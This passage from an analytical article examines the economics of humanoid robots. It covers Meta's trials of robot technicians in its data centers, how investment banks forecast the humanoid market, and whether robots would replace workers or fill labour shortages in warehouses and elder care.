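Employers have reason to pay more for a robot than families do because they can keep it busy. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and works at half a person's speed. A warehouse that ran it for 6,000 hours a year would replace 3,000 hours of human work, worth $60,000 at $20 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in four months, ignoring repairs, electricity and human help. A family with ten hours of chores a week has only 520 hours of work a year for it. Even if the family valued its time at $20 an hour, the robot would take almost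 two years to pay off, and most families don't currently pay anyone to do their chores.

Homes are also harder places to work, so it would make sense for a start-up that needed revenue to begin with businesses. Wang's mention of "customer engagements" fits that. But Meta already sells to consumers and wants a body for its AI assistant, so it has more reason to accept a slow start in the home.

The two aims overlap in elder care, which Pinto had named as a goal years before ARI. Care workers cook, clean and fetch things in people's homes, and families, insurers and governments pay them for it. A robot that could do half of this work would have a large market. But care also involves lifting frail people, and a fall or too tight a grip could seriously injure them. Elder care is therefore probably one of the last kinds of housework a humanoid should attempt.

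### Robots in Meta's data centers

Meta is already testing robots on one kind of paid work in its own buildings. Wired described the tests in August 2026, based on interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes them:

| Robot | Where | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Altoona, Iowa | Swapping network cables |
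| Kinova Gen3 arm | Not specified | Turning servers off and on |
| ABB machines | New Albany, Ohio | Reseating components |

Reseating means pulling out a part and pushing it back in, which often fixes a bad connection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the Ohio machine as an arm on something like a scissor lift. Meta also has a much simpler device that presses the power button on a Mac Mini, and older robots that move server racks or take inventory.

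The cable robots have been in trials since June 2025, but they are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish green status lights from red ones. Workers complain that robots spend too long charging and that people have to move some of them between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling for Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of machines it is spending so much on. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that the field had plenty of pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

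One anonymous worker nevertheless estimated that a successful system could take over as much as 80% of the work. The accounts differ on what the number covers. TechRepublic applies it to cable swapping and to the workload "in some roles", while Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*, applies it to the Kinova arm and to a facility's entire workload. TechRadar's summary reports it as 80% of technicians. TechRepublic's version is the most cautious and the most believable, but it is still one person's guess about a machine that doesn't work well enough yet.

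Losing 80% of the tasks also wouldn't necessarily mean losing 80% of the jobs, because Meta is building more data centers. If robots do a share *a* of the work and the total amount of work grows by a factor *g*, the number of technicians changes by a factor of

(1 − a) · g

If robots did 30% of the work and the total amount of work doubled, Meta would need 40% more technicians than it has now. If they did 80%, the total would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number employed.

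Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan responded that America has a shortage of skilled workers for its infrastructure boom and that "we need more workers, not fewer". Meta has started programs to train thousands of electricians, mechanical workers and plumbers each year. This is a good response to the general charge that data centers destroy jobs, but it doesn't address the worker's concern. Electricians and plumbers mostly build data centers and keep their power and cooling running, while the robots are being trained to maintain the servers, so Meta could be short of plumbers and still need fewer server technicians.

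No report connects these tests to the ARI team. The machines are mostly arms from outside suppliers, none is a walking humanoid, and the Altoona trial began almost a year before the acquisition. Infra Robotics, the data centers' robotics group, is separate from MSL. The ARI team might eventually help, since plugging in a cable is a good test of touch, but Meta hasn't announced plans for this.

### How banks forecast the market for humanoids

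Investment banks' forecasts for the humanoid robot market are very large and vary widely. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast annual sales of $38 billion by 2035. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast about $5 trillion a year by 2050, with around a billion humanoids in use.

Banks usually get to such figures in one of two ways. They can estimate how much human work robots will do:

value of work = jobs × share automated × annual wage

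Or they can estimate what people will spend on robots:

annual sales = robots sold per year × price

Goldman's forecast is of the latter kind. It expected manufacturers to ship 1.4 million robots in 2035, which implies a price of about $27,000 each. Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion forecast is for 2050 and includes supply chains, repairs and support as well as robots. Both forecasts can therefore be right, but only if the market grows by about 38% a year from 2035 to 2050. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, which Brooks acknowledged as a fast-growing exception, grew at that rate for eight years.

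Goldman's forecast of 1.4 million humanoids shipped in 2035 looks reachable. If companies ship 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow by about 45% a year, and they have recently been growing much faster. But most of today's buyers want robots for shows, research or data collection. Those markets will fill up long before shipments reach a million a year, so the forecast depends on robots becoming useful workers. It is also sensitive to a few assumptions. In 2022 Goldman estimated the market at only $6 billion, and it later raised that figure more than sixfold.

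Morgan Stanley's 2024 forecast for the United States is easier to take apart. It projected 63 million humanoids by 2050, affecting about 40% of employees and roughly $3 trillion in pay. With about 157 million jobs, the formula gives

157 million × 0.40 × $47,600 ≈ $3 trillion

The wage here is calculated from the other numbers. The $3 trillion is the pay for work that robots might do, not what robot makers would earn. If each robot cost $50,000 and lasted ten years, owners would spend about $315 billion a year to replace 6.3 million robots.

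The 40% is the most doubtful input, since robots in 2026 can't do most of these jobs at all. Changing it and leaving everything else alone gives:

| Share of jobs automated | Robots in use | Pay affected | Annual robot sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63 million | $3 trillion | $315 billion |
| 20% | 31 million | $1.5 trillion | $157 billion |
| 10% | 16 million | $750 billion | $79 billion |
| 1% | 1.6 million | $75 billion | $8 billion |

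This assumes that one robot replaces one worker. A robot that works at half a person's speed for two and a half times as many hours would do the work of 1.25 people, so the assumption is reasonable for a warehouse that runs around the clock. In a shop that opens eight hours a day, the same robot would replace only half a worker.

Even in the optimistic rows, robot software is not an obvious way to pay for Meta's data centers. If every American humanoid used Meta's software, 6.3 million robots a year would bring in $12.6 billion at the $2,000 license fee assumed earlier. That is only 5% of the capital spending that S&P projects for 2028, and it would arrive more than 20 years later. Selling whole robots or earning money abroad would improve the figures, but robotics would still be a long-term bet that advertising has to fund.

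### Would humanoids replace workers or fill vacancies?

Meta's layoffs are poor evidence on this question. The people who lost their jobs mostly worked at computers, and the AI that executives hoped would replace them was software. That software could improve quickly without robots getting any better at handling a wet glass. The Meta worker who gave the 80% estimate drew the same distinction, saying that those who did physical tasks had thought they "were safe for a while".

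Better evidence comes from warehouses. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which the robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and didn't reflect its overall hiring plans. If the team was right, the loss would be hard to see, because the jobs would never be created and nobody would be laid off from them. TechRepublic expects something similar at Meta, where reliable robots would let the company add data centers faster than it adds technicians.

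The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that, between 1990 and 2007, each additional factory robot per 1,000 American workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. Most robots then were fixed arms, and many were used in car plants. Workers who lost jobs to them could look for other manual work, such as in a warehouse or hotel. A general-purpose humanoid of the kind Wang wants might replace workers in those jobs too, so if ARI's founders succeed, the harm could be greater than the factory evidence suggests.

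People who favor humanoids reply that employers already can't find enough workers, and that the shortage will get worse as populations age. Japan's government expects the country to be short of about 570,000 care workers by 2040. In the United States, Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute have estimated that 1.9 million factory jobs could go unfilled by 2033. Goldman based its original 2022 forecast on this reasoning, assuming that robots would fill a small part of the gaps in manufacturing and elder care. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT goes further, arguing that in some jobs "workers want to be replaced", according to a TechRadar headline.

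A 2025 study of Japanese nursing homes by Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston gives this side some support. Homes that adopted robots tended to employ more people and keep them longer, and care workers spent a larger share of their time on tasks that involve human touch. But the robots included monitoring systems and lifting aids, which help with only part of a carer's job. Growing homes may also be more likely to buy robots. The findings are encouraging about machines that assist care workers, but they provide little evidence about a machine that could do most of their work.

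Whether there is a "shortage" of workers also depends partly on the wage. Home care aides in the United States earned a median of about $35,000 a year in 2024. An employer who can't fill a job at that wage might fill it at $50,000, but somebody would have to pay the difference, and an aging country may not have enough workers at any affordable wage.

Robots could hold that wage down even where nobody loses a job. An employer who can get an hour's worth of work from a robot for $16, as in the earlier example, has little reason to pay a person $20 for it. Older people and their families would get cheaper care, but the aides who stayed would miss out on the raise a shortage would otherwise have brought.

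Humanoids are still too rare to have had much effect in either direction. About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of 2026, and Meta laid off more people than that in one day.
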